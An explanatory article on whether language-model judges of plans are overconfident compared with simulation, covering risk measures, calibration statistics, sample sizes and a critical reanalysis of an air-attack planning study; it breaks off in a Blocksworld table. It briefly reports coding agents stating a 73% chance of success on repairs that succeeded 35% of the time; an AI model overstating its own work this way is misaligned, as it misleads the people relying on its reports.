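# Overconfidence in language-model judgements of plans, measured against simulation

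## Judging a plan on paper and running it in a simulator

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write plans, and people also use them to assess plans. The model takes a description of the plan and returns an assessment, such as a statement that the plan looks sound, a score of four out of five, or a 90% chance of success. Many kinds of plan can also be tested in a computer simulation, which can run the same plan hundreds of times under different chance conditions and record how often it goes wrong and how badly. The two results may disagree, and the usual worry is that the language model's assessment is more optimistic than the simulation's results.

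Suppose a pharmacy wants to send medicine across town by drone. Before take-off, the operator fixes a plan of ten straight legs, each with a height, a speed and a turning point at its end. The operator wants to know whether the plan will work.

### What the judge reads and what the simulator does

A language-model judge gets the plan as text. The prompt might include the ten legs, the parcel's weight, the battery's capacity, a forecast of gusty wind, and a rule that the drone must stay five metres clear of buildings. The judge may answer with a score, a rank among several routes, a verdict of fly or don't fly, or a probability. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes and tests plans for simulated air attacks, has a language model mark each plan from 1 to 5 on qualities such as path smoothness and threat avoidance, then adds up the weighted marks. *Agentic Uncertainty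 Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that a software repair would succeed.

Simulation can test a stated probability directly. If a model gives a route a 90% chance of delivery, we can run a hundred simulated flights and compare the share that deliver with 90%. We can test a score of four out of five this way only after someone decides what delivery rate it stands for, and a pass-or-fail verdict only after someone decides how reliable a route must be to pass.

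The model may reason at length about wind and batteries before it answers. Still, no flight takes place. In a simulator one does, in small steps. At any moment the program holds a state: the drone's position, speed and remaining charge, and the wind around it. The program takes the action that the plan prescribes for that moment, draws a random gust, and computes the next state from all three:

s(t+1) = T( s(t), a(t), ξ(t) )

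Here s is the state, a the action, ξ the element of chance and T the rules of motion. The program repeats this step from each new state until the drone lands, crashes or runs out of time. One full run is a rollout, and the sequence of states it produces is a trajectory. The combat simulator that Huang and colleagues used runs for at most 20 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, so a rollout has at most 200 steps. Its formula also includes the moves of an opponent who reacts.

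Each new set of simulated gusts gives a different trajectory from the same plan. Chance can enter elsewhere too. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, allow for it in the starting state (the drone may not be exactly where the satellite signal puts it), in each step from one state to the next, and in the simulator's own settings (the parcel's weight may not be known exactly). The plan itself stays fixed. Huang and colleagues barred the attacking side from replanning during a run, so that the result would reflect the plan rather than improvisation. A drone with a fixed plan can still correct its course. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, simulate a robot whose controller keeps steering back towards a planned path, which is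 roughly what an autopilot does.

People call a simulator "high-fidelity" when it models movement, timing, chance and interaction in detail, but a simulator can be high-fidelity in some respects and not in others. For example, a drone simulator might model wind very well but include no other aircraft.

### Putting a number on the risk

The obvious thing to count is failed deliveries. Let Y be 1 for a flight that fails to deliver and 0 for one that delivers. The probability of failure is

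q = Pr(Y = 1)

and the estimate of it is the number of failed rollouts divided by the number of rollouts. Twelve failures in 100 flights give 12%.

That figure leaves out whatever happened on the way to a successful delivery. A drone can brush past a balcony at two metres and still set the medicine down on the right doorstep. To catch this, the measure has to cover the whole trajectory. If d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest building at time t, the worst moment of the flight is

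g = max over t of ( 5 − d(t) )

and the probability that the drone breaks the five-metre limit at any moment is Pr(g > 0). Vincent and colleagues write safety requirements in this way, as a function of the whole trajectory that must not rise above zero, and an operator can then demand that Pr(g ≤ 0) be at least 99%, say. Suppose that six of the twelve failed flights came too close to a building, and so did nine of the 88 successful ones. The probability of breaking the limit is then 15%, and 21 flights in a hundred had something wrong with them, although only 12 count as failures.

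Neither number separates a parcel in a hedge from a drone through a windscreen. For that, each flight needs a loss, J, in euros for instance. Say that the 88 deliveries cost nothing, seven failures cost 20 euros each, and the five worst cost 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 8,000 euros. The average loss is about 101 euros a flight, which sounds bearable. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the expected loss in the worst few per cent of runs. Its definition rests on a simpler quantity, the value at risk: VaR(γ) is the smallest loss that a share γ of all flights does not exceed. For the worst 5%,

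CVaR = (1 / 0.05) × ∫ VaR(γ) dγ, with γ running from 0.95 to 1.

With 100 equally likely rollouts, CVaR at 95% is the mean of the five highest costs, here 2,000 euros. The value at risk at 95% is only 20 euros, and it would still be 20 euros if the worst crash had cost eight million. Vincent and colleagues give this insensitivity to the tail as the reason for preferring CVaR in some uses. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) calls CVaR a measure of "how bad is bad" and finds that CVaR, the expected cost and the worst case all satisfy six axioms for a sensible measure of risk, while value at risk does not. Notation varies between papers. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) labels CVaR by the size of the tail, so its 5% is the 95% of other authors.

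Trajectory-level risk is the probability and severity of bad outcomes across all the trajectories a plan can produce. Huang and colleagues argue that judgements made from text tend to miss this risk. Their ranking of seven attack plans tests this claim.

### Ten legs at 97% each

A reader of the drone's plan, human or otherwise, is likely to take it leg by leg. Suppose each leg has a 97% chance of going well. None of them looks worrying. If the legs are independent, the chance that all ten go well is

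0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one flight in four fails. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round: with a success rate p per step, the overall chance falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 97% a leg, the drone's chance drops below one half at the 23rd leg. At 99% it lasts until the 69th, so two extra points of reliability triple the length of route that the drone can manage. Their derivation assumes that the success rate is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that no error is ever put right.

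How often do these assumptions hold? Weather is enough to break them. Imagine that nine days in ten are calm and every leg succeeds, while on the tenth day a storm cuts each leg's chance to 70%. Over many days any single leg succeeds 97% of the time, exactly as before. But the whole route now succeeds on every calm day and on about 3% of stormy ones, which makes 90% overall instead of 74%. In general, ten legs that each fail 3% of the time allow an overall success rate anywhere between 70%, when no two failures ever fall on the same flight, and 97%, when they all do. (Multiplication is exact if each 97% means the chance of completing that leg once the drone has completed all the earlier ones. The trouble starts when somebody estimates the legs separately and then multiplies.)

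The resulting error can be large. On one simulated path where the true risk of collision was about 1%, Janson and colleagues found that adding up the risks at separate points along the path gave about 23%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding a collision at each point, as if the points were independent, gave a risk of about 20%. The risks at nearby points are correlated, because a gust that pushes the robot off course at one point is still pushing it at the next. As the path is divided into finer pieces, the risk estimated by multiplying climbs towards 100%, whatever the true risk is.

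Multiplication exaggerates the danger there. It can also understate the danger if the 97% comes from looking at the first leg and early trouble makes later trouble more likely. For example, a headwind on leg two drains charge that the drone needs on leg nine. Sinha and colleagues found something similar in language models that had to keep a long running sum. Planting mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers made its later answers worse, though models that reason at length before answering largely escaped the effect. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of systems built from several cooperating language models. The original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and the median gap before it surfaced was two thirds of the run. A language model did the tracing, so the exact figures should be treated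 with some caution, but a fault that stays in the system for most of a run is hard to reconcile with independent steps. If an autopilot can find its way back to the route, multiplication overstates the danger, because the formula treats the error as fatal.

Researchers disagree about which of these effects dominates for AI agents, which are models that act over many steps with software tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant rate of failure per unit of task length, so that an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. Ord has since concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves behind this second conclusion cannot support it, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant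 failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of one task provide information that the curves lack. In data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence.

An average success rate of 74% over many routes may mean that every route works about three times in four, or that three routes in four nearly always work and the fourth almost never does. The pharmacy can find out which only by flying the same routes repeatedly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as only a useful baseline, partly because real long runs often either go well or derail completely. It seems right to treat the 74% the same way.

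### Overconfident, undiscerning, or in the wrong order

A judge can be wrong about plans in several ways, and published work often conflates them. In this example, which uses invented figures, the pharmacy has five candidate routes. The judge states a probability of delivery for each, and the simulator flies each one 100 times.

| Route | Judge's probability | Success rate in 100 rollouts | Judge's rank | Simulator's rank |
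|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 85% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 85% | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| D | 80% | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 75% | 35% | 5 | 5 |

The judge's mean confidence is 85% and the success rate in the simulator is 60%, a gap of 25 percentage points. This gap is the simplest form of overconfidence, and Kaddour and colleagues use the same measure. Its weakness is that opposite errors cancel. If a judge gives 90% to one route and 30% to another, and both succeed 60% of the time, the gap is zero even though the judge is wrong by 30 points on each. Calibration is stricter because it requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies across the whole scale, so that routes given 90% succeed nine times in ten and routes given 30% succeed three times in ten.

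The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Route D had a stated probability of 80% and succeeded in 40 of 100 runs. Each success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which averages to 0.40. A judge who said 40% would have scored 0.24, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 on any route. Of route D's 0.40, 0.24 comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and 0.16 is the square of the 40-point error.

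Discrimination is a separate measure of whether plans that work get higher scores than plans that don't, whatever the level of the scores. Suppose the pharmacy counts a route as good if it succeeds at least 75% of the time, which makes A and B good and C, D and E bad. There are six ways to pair a good route with a bad one, and the judge scored the good route higher in all six. The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the share of these pairs ordered correctly, with ties counting half. Here it is 1.0, the highest possible value, while random guessing would average 0.5. So a judge can be 25 points overconfident and still rank every good route above every bad one. A judge that gives 60% to all five routes has no gap between its average score and the average success rate, but is useless for choosing between them. A real judge may have both faults.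 When agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished software repairs, Kaddour and colleagues recorded an average stated chance of success of 73% against an actual success rate of 35%, with an AUROC of 0.58.

Many judges return only a verdict, and the natural measure for these is the false-positive rate, the share of bad plans that the judge accepts. If the pharmacy flies every route the judge rates at 80% or more, it accepts A, B, C and D. These include two of the three bad routes, so the false-positive rate is 67%. (The share of accepted routes that are bad is different, at two in four.) Raising the threshold to 90% would cut the false-positive rate to zero without any change in the judge, so the rate depends on both the judge and the threshold.

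That leaves the order. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of n plans by the difference d between each plan's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the table only A and B have changed places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the judge also reverses the bad routes, to E, D, C, ρ falls to 0.5, although discrimination is still perfect because every good route ranks above every bad one. The order of the bad routes hardly matters to a pharmacy that needs only a good route, but it matters a good deal if A and B are closed and somebody has to pick the least bad of the rest.

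A ranking on its own cannot show overconfidence. If 25 points were taken off each of the judge's probabilities in the table, they would run from 70% down to 50% and average 60%, the same as the simulator's average. The gap would disappear, but the order, ρ and the AUROC would not change. An experiment that reports only how a language model and a simulator ranked some plans can therefore show that the model put them in the wrong order, but not whether it overestimated their chances of success. Marks out of five don't show this either, unless somebody has tied the marks to success rates.

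### How many rollouts are enough

The success rates in the table are estimates from 100 flights each. For a route that succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or four points, so the 95% margin is about eight points either way. The estimates for routes A and B differ by only five points, so the judge's one apparent ranking mistake may not be a mistake. Distinguishing a five-point difference from sampling noise would take roughly 450 flights of each route.

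A route that shows no failures in 100 rollouts can still have a true failure rate of about 3%. If the true rate were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 3%. With the same 5% threshold, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. Vincent and colleagues give a general rule that also covers records with some failures. They set the upper limit at the largest failure rate for which a record this good or better would still occur with probability 5%, or whatever error rate the user chooses. The rule holds for simulators of any complexity, provided that the runs are independent and the simulator is accurate, which is a large assumption.

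If a plan succeeds in two of three runs, the report might give its success rate as 67%. By the rule, though, its failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to about 86%, so three runs are too few to show whether the plan is excellent or hopeless.

Estimating the rate of a rare disaster takes far more flights. According to Janson and colleagues, the relative error of a simple count is about 1/√(np) for an event of probability p in n runs. If the drone crashes once in a thousand flights, estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) takes about 100,000 rollouts. Their remedy is importance sampling. It simulates violent gusts more often than they occur, then gives each of those flights less weight, in proportion to how much likelier the simulation made it. CVaR also takes many rollouts, for the same reason. By the formulas of Vincent and colleagues, an upper limit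 on the 95% value at risk that holds with 95% confidence takes at least 59 rollouts, and one on CVaR takes at least 600. Even then, somebody has to state in advance the largest loss that a flight could cause, because without a cap one unseen catastrophe could raise the average to any figure.

Choosing the best of several plans makes the limits less reliable. If the pharmacy works out a 95% limit for each of its five routes and flies the one with the best limit, the 95% no longer applies to that route, which may have come out best because of lucky gusts in the simulator. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the five is wrong can be as high as 25%. Vincent and colleagues correct for the number of candidates. A simpler precaution is to simulate the chosen route another hundred times and count only those runs.

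## Seven attack plans ranked by a language model, by experts and by a combat simulator

Huang and colleagues published their air-attack study in May 2026. They warn in the introduction that on long tasks with many constraints, language models may give "overconfident judgments that fail to reflect trajectory-level risks in high-fidelity simulation". Most of the paper describes a system for writing attack plans and an opponent for testing them. The evidence on text judgements comes from a short case study near the end, in which a language model, human experts and a simulator each ranked the same seven plans.

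### The simulator and its opponent

The combat simulator, ACTS (Asymmetric Combat Tactic Simulator), uses a flat map of 260 by 160 units, with no altitude. Attacking bombers and fighters try to destroy a command centre, which ground units and patrol aircraft defend. At each step, the program moves everything, determines which units can fire at which targets, and draws a random number to decide whether each shot hits. The chance of a hit is highest at close range, falls with distance, and is zero beyond the weapon's reach. An effective attack temporarily suppresses a defending unit, making it fire more slowly and hit less often. The run ends when the command centre is gone, all the attackers are gone, or 20 seconds have passed.

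"High-fidelity" here means that the simulator models movement, range, random hits, suppression and damage in two dimensions. Huang and colleagues leave a third dimension and more complex terrain to future work.

The attackers follow their plan exactly, while the defenders adapt. In the study's main test setting, the defence uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict where the attackers will go next, so that it can respond before they arrive. The researchers trained this model further on records of simulated battles, giving extra weight to the most valuable units, such as bombers. The paper calls it a world model, meaning a model that predicts how a situation will develop. Its average error in predicted position was 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the best of seven general-purpose models.

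This is a harsh test of a plan because the simulated crews must follow it while their opponents can adapt. Real crews would presumably turn away from dangers that the simulated ones fly into. A bad result shows that a plan is dangerous when followed blindly, which is fair to measure but doesn't predict what trained people would do with the same plan.

### What the language model scored

On the scoring sheet in an appendix, each plan gets marks from 1 to 5 for path smoothness, threat avoidance, resource consumption, tactical coordination and the feasibility of engaging the target. The weighted total gives a preliminary order before any simulation. The main text has a slightly different list of criteria: tactical intent, coordination between aircraft, physical feasibility and avoidance of risk. Huang and colleagues don't name the language model that ranked the plans or give the weights or marks,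 so readers can't tell whether plans ranked next to each other were far apart or practically tied.

Neither list asks how likely the plan is to succeed. The simulation score does include that:

PQS = λ₁ · MSR − λ₂ · CLA − λ₃ · Φ(ADE)

PQS is the plan quality score. MSR, the mission success rate, is the share of runs in which the attackers destroy the target. CLA measures the average loss of aircraft and use of ammunition per run. ADE is the simulated aircraft's average distance from their planned positions, and Φ converts that distance to a common scale. The three λs are weights, and the paper doesn't give their values either.

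The two scores measure partly different things. The scoring sheet gives marks for path smoothness, which has no term of its own in the simulation score, while the simulation score deducts points for straying from the planned route, which has no line on the sheet. A judge that predicted every run perfectly and filled in the sheet as asked could still rank the plans differently from the simulator. Some of the disagreement in the case study may therefore come from this mismatch rather than from poor judgement.

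### Where the three rankings differ

These are the ranks, with 1 the best.

| Plan | Language model | Experts | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The study reports no correlations, but they are easy to work out with Spearman's formula. The language model's ranks differ from the simulator's by 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0 places. The squares of these differences add up to 10, so

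ρ = 1 − (6 × 10) / (7 × 48) ≈ 0.82

The experts' ranking matches the simulator's except that plans 1 and 6 are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.96.

Both correlations are high, and most of the language model's errors are in the middle of its ranking. It has the same top three plans as the simulator, with the same plan first, and both rank plan 7 last. The simulator ranks plans 5, 3 and 2 fourth, fifth and sixth, and the language model ranks them in the reverse order. If the model had swapped plans 2 and 5, its correlation would have been 0.96, the same as the experts'.

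Plan 2 is the one that the language model overrated. Huang and colleagues describe it as reasonable on paper, but in simulation the defence anticipated its movements and the attackers took heavy losses. Plan 5 went the other way. The model put it sixth, while the simulated aircraft avoided much of the fire and protected one another well enough for fourth place. Both explanations concern where aircraft are at particular moments relative to a defence that moves, which is hard to work out from a written list of actions. That fits the warning in the introduction. The experts, however, placed both plans exactly where the simulator did, so it can't be impossible to see these things without a simulator. (The paper doesn't say how many experts took part, or whether they saw maps, text or both.)

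How much the errors matter depends on what the ranking is for. For choosing only the best plan, the language model was more useful than the experts, who put plan 1 first. Someone using the model to pick three plans for simulation would also have lost nothing. But if plans 1, 4 and 6 had been unavailable, the model's next choice would have been plan 2, the worst of the middle three.

The paper concludes that simulation can expose "pseudo-optimal" plans, which look good in text but prove fragile in action. None of its seven plans is a clear example. The plan that looked best in text also did best in simulation, and plan 2 had looked only middling in text.

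### Why the ranks cannot show overconfidence

As with the pharmacy's five routes, the order of the plans doesn't show how optimistic the language model was. The model ranked plans 2 and 4 a total of three places too high, and plans 5 and 1 a total of three places too low. These two totals are equal in any ranking, so plan 2's high place isn't evidence that the model was optimistic about the plans overall.

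To test the claim about overconfidence, the researchers would have had to ask the model for the probability that each plan would destroy its target, and perhaps how many aircraft the attackers would lose. They could then have compared these estimates with the simulation results. This would have taken little extra work, because the plans were already in the simulator. Without such estimates, plan 2 is evidence only that a language model can rank a fragile plan too high.

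### What seven plans can support

Seven plans can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Of these, 86 agree with the simulator's ranking at least as well as the language model's did, so a random ranking would do at least as well about 1.7% of the time. According to a table of critical values from the University of Washington, a correlation between two rankings of seven items has to exceed 0.786 to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.929 at the 1% level. The model's correlation with the simulator exceeds the first threshold, and the experts' exceeds both. The model's ranking therefore seems to reflect some real information about how the plans would do in the simulator.

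Even this modest conclusion depends on plan 7, which is last in all three rankings. Without it, the model's correlation drops to 0.71, below the six-item threshold of 0.829 even at the 10% level. The experts' correlation drops only to 0.94, which still passes the 5% threshold.

The rankings are only weak evidence that the experts judge plans better than the model. Seven plans form 21 pairs, of which the model ordered 17 as the simulator did and the experts ordered 20, a difference of only three. A rough 95% interval for the model's correlation with the simulator runs from about 0.2 to 0.97, so the model could be nearly useless as a judge or as good as these experts. These calculations also treat the simulator's order as exact, although it comes from random runs.

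The choice of plans may also have affected the results. All seven came from the study's own planning system, which explores routes, assesses the situation, writes the plan and applies a rule-based check that sends faulty plans back for repair. This process had probably removed the crudest mistakes before the language model ranked the plans. Plans that are all fairly good are generally harder to rank than a mixture of good and hopeless ones, so the case study may understate how well the model would do on a more varied set. But the authors call the seven plans "representative" without saying how they picked them. If they picked plans partly because the rankings disagreed in interesting ways, the case study exaggerates the disagreement.

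In a larger comparison from computer security, the correlation between language-model scores and a reference varied widely across test cases, even though the kind of judge and the kind of task stayed the same. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) compared the average score from a panel of language-model evaluators with a formally calculated risk, which came from a formula rather than a simulation. The panel scored portfolios of defences that a defender could choose under different budgets. There were seven test cases, each built on a different graph, with 96 portfolios in one and 128 in each of the others. With the sign reversed so that higher means better agreement, the rank correlations were 0.87, 0.58, 0.73, 0.56, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.27. All the scenarios in the combat study share one battlefield template, so its correlation of 0.82, from seven plans, is a weak guide to the correlation on another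 battlefield.

### Success rates that do not fit the ranking

Before the case study, the same paper reports an experiment that also uses seven "representative" candidate plans, numbered 1 to 7. The experiment measured how often each plan succeeded against three versions of the defence: one with no prediction model, one with a prediction model that had standard training, and one with an otherwise identical model trained with the extra weight on valuable units.

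| Plan | No prediction model | Standard training | Weighted training | Simulator's rank in the case study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 66.0% | 80.0% | 53.3% | 6 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 5 |
| 4 | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 3 |
| 5 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 4 |
| 6 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 1 |
| 7 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 7 |

Huang and colleagues don't say whether these are the seven plans of the case study. If they are, the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Plan 7 has the highest success rate against the defence with weighted training, which the study uses for its main test. In the case study it ranks last, with the comment that it failed under concentrated fire.

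Plans 1 and 2 also seem inconsistent, ranking second and sixth despite having the same success rate, 53.3%. Losses, which the simulation score also counts, may explain the difference, since the authors describe plan 1 as drawing little fire and plan 2 as suffering badly. This explanation works less well for plan 7. Its losses would have to be heavy enough to outweigh the best success rate of the seven, and even then "failed" would be an odd word for a plan that succeeds in almost three runs out of four.

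To measure the conflict, we rank the plans by success rate against the defence with weighted training, giving tied plans their average rank. The correlation between this order and the case study's rankings is −0.19 for the simulator, −0.28 for the experts and −0.39 for the language model. If the plans are the same, all three rankings tend slightly to place less successful plans higher.

If they are different plans, there is no contradiction, but we also have no information about how often the ranked plans succeeded. The comments in the case study help little, because they describe plan 3 as having completed its mission and plan 7 as having failed, as if each had been run once. A plan tested many times has a success rate, which is seldom 0% or 100%. The comments may describe one typical run of each plan, or the ranking itself may rest on very few runs.

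A simpler reason not to read much into the success rates is that the differences between them could be due to chance. The rates in the weighted-training column are all multiples of 1/15, with 53.3% equal to 8/15, 60% to 9/15, 66.7% to 10/15 and 73.3% to 11/15. If each plan had 15 runs, the seven plans succeeded 8, 8, 8, 9, 10, 9 and 11 times. Seven equally good plans, each with a true success rate of 60%, would show at least this much spread about nine times in ten. The column is therefore no evidence that plan 7 is better than plan 1, or that any of the plans differ in success rate.

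The figures in the other two columns are consistent with 50 runs per plan and 10 runs per plan, and neither column shows more variation than chance could easily produce, so some change in the order of the plans from one opponent to another is to be expected. Plan 3 is the best of the seven against the defence with no prediction model but shares last place against the one with weighted training. The rank correlation between those two columns is 0.33. The standard-training column has a correlation of 0.00 with the weighted-training column and −0.61 with the one with no prediction model. The language model's 0.82 in the case study is higher than all three, but these correlations compare success rates alone, while the case study's order also takes costs into account.

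Plan 1 succeeded 90% of the time against the defence with standard training, compared with 62% against a defence with no prediction at all. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled the prediction model. They may be right, but small samples may also account for the difference. A plan with a true success rate of 62% will succeed at least nine times in ten runs about 6% of the time, so one such result among seven plans is not surprising.

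### The same plans against three opponents

The study's largest comparison measures how the result depends on the opponent. Here the plans came from general-purpose language models. Each version of the opponent, which the authors call a "validator", fights the plans rather than checking them against rules. The basic version, labelled No_Brain, has no prediction model. In another, GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, directs the defence. In the last, the defence has the trained prediction model.

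| Plans written by | Scenario | Success against basic opponent | Success against GLM-5 | Success against trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | easy | 6.67% | 66.67% | 4.00% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | difficult | 4.00% | 33.33% | 1.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | easy | 58.67% | 100.00% | 48.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | difficult | 54.67% | 73.33% | 50.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | easy | 53.33% | 53.33% | 44.00% |
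| DeepSeek-V3 | difficult | 65.33% | 100.00% | 53.33% |

GLM-5 also wrote its own plans, but the researchers did not have it defend against them because it would then have been evaluating its own work. Those plans succeeded in 28.00% of easy runs against the basic opponent and 26.67% against the trained one, and never succeeded in the difficult scenario.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's easy-scenario plans work two times in three against GLM-5 but hardly ever against the other opponents, so the GLM-5 result alone would make them look decent. The authors warn that a weak opponent can lead to overestimates of fragile plans. A simulator can therefore overrate a plan, just as people fear a language model will when it reads the text, and a simulated success rate means little unless we know who was defending.

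Plans succeeded less often against the trained opponent than against the basic one, but not by much. Over the eight pairings of planner and scenario, including GLM-5's own plans, the average success rate was 34% against the basic opponent and 28.5% against the trained one. It was lower against the trained opponent in seven pairings and zero against both in the other. According to the paper's abstract, the trained opponent raises the average suppression rate (the share of runs in which the plan fails) by 31.8% compared with a rule-based one. That number doesn't obviously follow from the reported figures. Across the eight pairings, the failure rate rises from 66% to 71.5%, a relative increase of 8%. For the seven numbered plans, it rises from 29% to 40%, a relative increase of 39%.

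The results of the study's own planning system also depend on the opponent. Its plans succeeded 86% of the time against the basic opponent, compared with 72% for plans that a single language model wrote in one step. The system's plans averaged 61% against the trained opponent, but the two experiments may have used different scenarios, so the change of opponent may not explain the whole 25-point drop. The 19.4% improvement in mission success claimed in the abstract is the relative increase from 72% to 86%, measured against the basic opponent.

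Success rates also don't capture the opponent's full effect. In the difficult scenario, the success rate of plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only slightly, from 54.67% against the basic opponent to 50.67% against the trained one, but the average number of attacking aircraft lost per run rose about sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.96. This is the paper's clearest sign of trajectory-level risk, because a judge could estimate the chance of success about right and still miss most of the damage along the way.

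But the study reports only the averages of these losses, so readers cannot calculate CVaR or see how bad the worst runs were.

Some definitions in the appendix don't match the tables, but those in the main text do. The appendix defines attrition as the share of friendly units lost, which can't exceed 1, yet the tables have values as high as 2.52. It defines the suppression rate as hits divided by shots fired, which would give the trained opponent a rate of 16% against Qwen3-Max-Thinking's easy-scenario plans, where the table has 96%. It also calls CLA, the cost term in the simulation score, "constraint-level accuracy".

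### Three runs where the appendix promises a hundred

The appendix gives 100 repetitions, with random seeds numbered from 1 to 100, but simple arithmetic shows that some of the results cannot have come from 100 repetitions.

The results for Qwen3-Max-Thinking's easy-scenario plans against GLM-5 appear to come from only three runs. The success rate is 66.67%, which is impossible with 100 runs and, for any plausible number of runs, requires a multiple of three. On average, the plans lost 0.67 aircraft per run, while the defenders fired 62.33 shots and scored 10.00 hits. Over three runs, these figures correspond to two successes, two aircraft lost, 187 shots and 30 hits. With 99 runs, the averages could have ended in almost any decimals, so it would take several coincidences for all of them to match whole totals over three runs. The difficult-scenario row for the same planner has the same pattern,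 with 33.33% success and averages of 2.00, 21.33 and 138.33.

The same reasoning gives the smallest number of runs that fits each of the GLM-5 rows.

| Plans written by | Scenario | Success against GLM-5 | Smallest number of runs that fits | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | easy | 66.67% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | difficult | 33.33% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | easy | 100.00% | 12 | 12 |
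| Gemini 3.1 Pro | difficult | 73.33% | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | easy | 53.33% | 15 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | difficult | 100.00% | 6 | 6 |

These counts are inferred from rounded figures, and Huang and colleagues state none of them. The inference is firmer for the four rows with success rates below 100%, which cannot come from 100 runs. The two rows with perfect success could, since any figure with two decimals could. But their other averages are all twelfths in one row and sixths in the other, which would be quite a coincidence with 100 runs and is guaranteed with 12 and 6.

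All the rows for the basic and trained opponents are consistent with 75 runs, while the experiment that compared versions of the planning system is consistent with 100. So the number of runs seems to have varied between experiments, and the GLM-5 opponent had by far the fewest. GLM-5 may have had so few because a large language model that directs a battle step by step is slow and expensive to run, or because many of its runs failed and dropped out of the results.

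The 66.67% success rate against GLM-5 comes from two successes in three runs. By the same rule for small samples as before, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to about 98%, so the size of the gap between it and the 6.67% against the basic opponent is close to unknown. The direction of the gap is more certain, because the 6.67% comes from 5 successes in 75 runs, and if GLM-5 had been an equally hard opponent, two or more successes in three runs would have come up only about once in 50 tries.

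The six rows together are stronger evidence. Using the smallest counts, 40 of the 54 runs against GLM-5 succeeded, whereas 27 or 28 would have succeeded at the basic opponent's success rates. That difference is too large to be luck if the runs are independent and cover the same mix of plans. The second condition is doubtful, because three runs can include at most three different plans, and if those were the good ones, GLM-5 would look like a weak opponent even if it wasn't.

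The researchers have put their code online and offer their data on request. A log of individual runs would give the true counts and show whether plan 7 in the table of success rates is the same plan as the plan 7 that came last in the case study.

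## Block-stacking and cooking plans checked step by step by a program

In the air-attack study, chance, an adaptive opponent and unpublished weights make it hard to tell how badly the language model misjudged a plan. Symbolic planning has none of these. The world is a list of facts, each action changes the list in a fixed way, and the same plan always ends in the same state, so a single run shows whether the plan works. If a language model still approves a plan that fails, difficult physics and bad luck can't explain the error.

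### Three blocks on a table

Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains, lists the objects, the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are facts that it adds to the state or deletes from it. If a(i) is the i-th action of the plan, the state after it is

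s(i) = ( s(i−1) − Del(a(i)) ) ∪ Add(a(i))

This is the drone's rule of motion without the randomness. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold in the state just before it and the goal holds in the final state.

In Blocksworld, the standard test problem, a hand moves blocks on a table one at a time. It can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning nothing sits on top of it. It can set a block down on the table or on another clear block. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands next to them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Here is a plan with six steps.

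| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Met | Hand holds C; A and B are clear |
| 2 | Put C on the table | Met | Hand empty; all three blocks are clear |
| 3 | Pick up A | Met | Hand holds A; B and C are clear |
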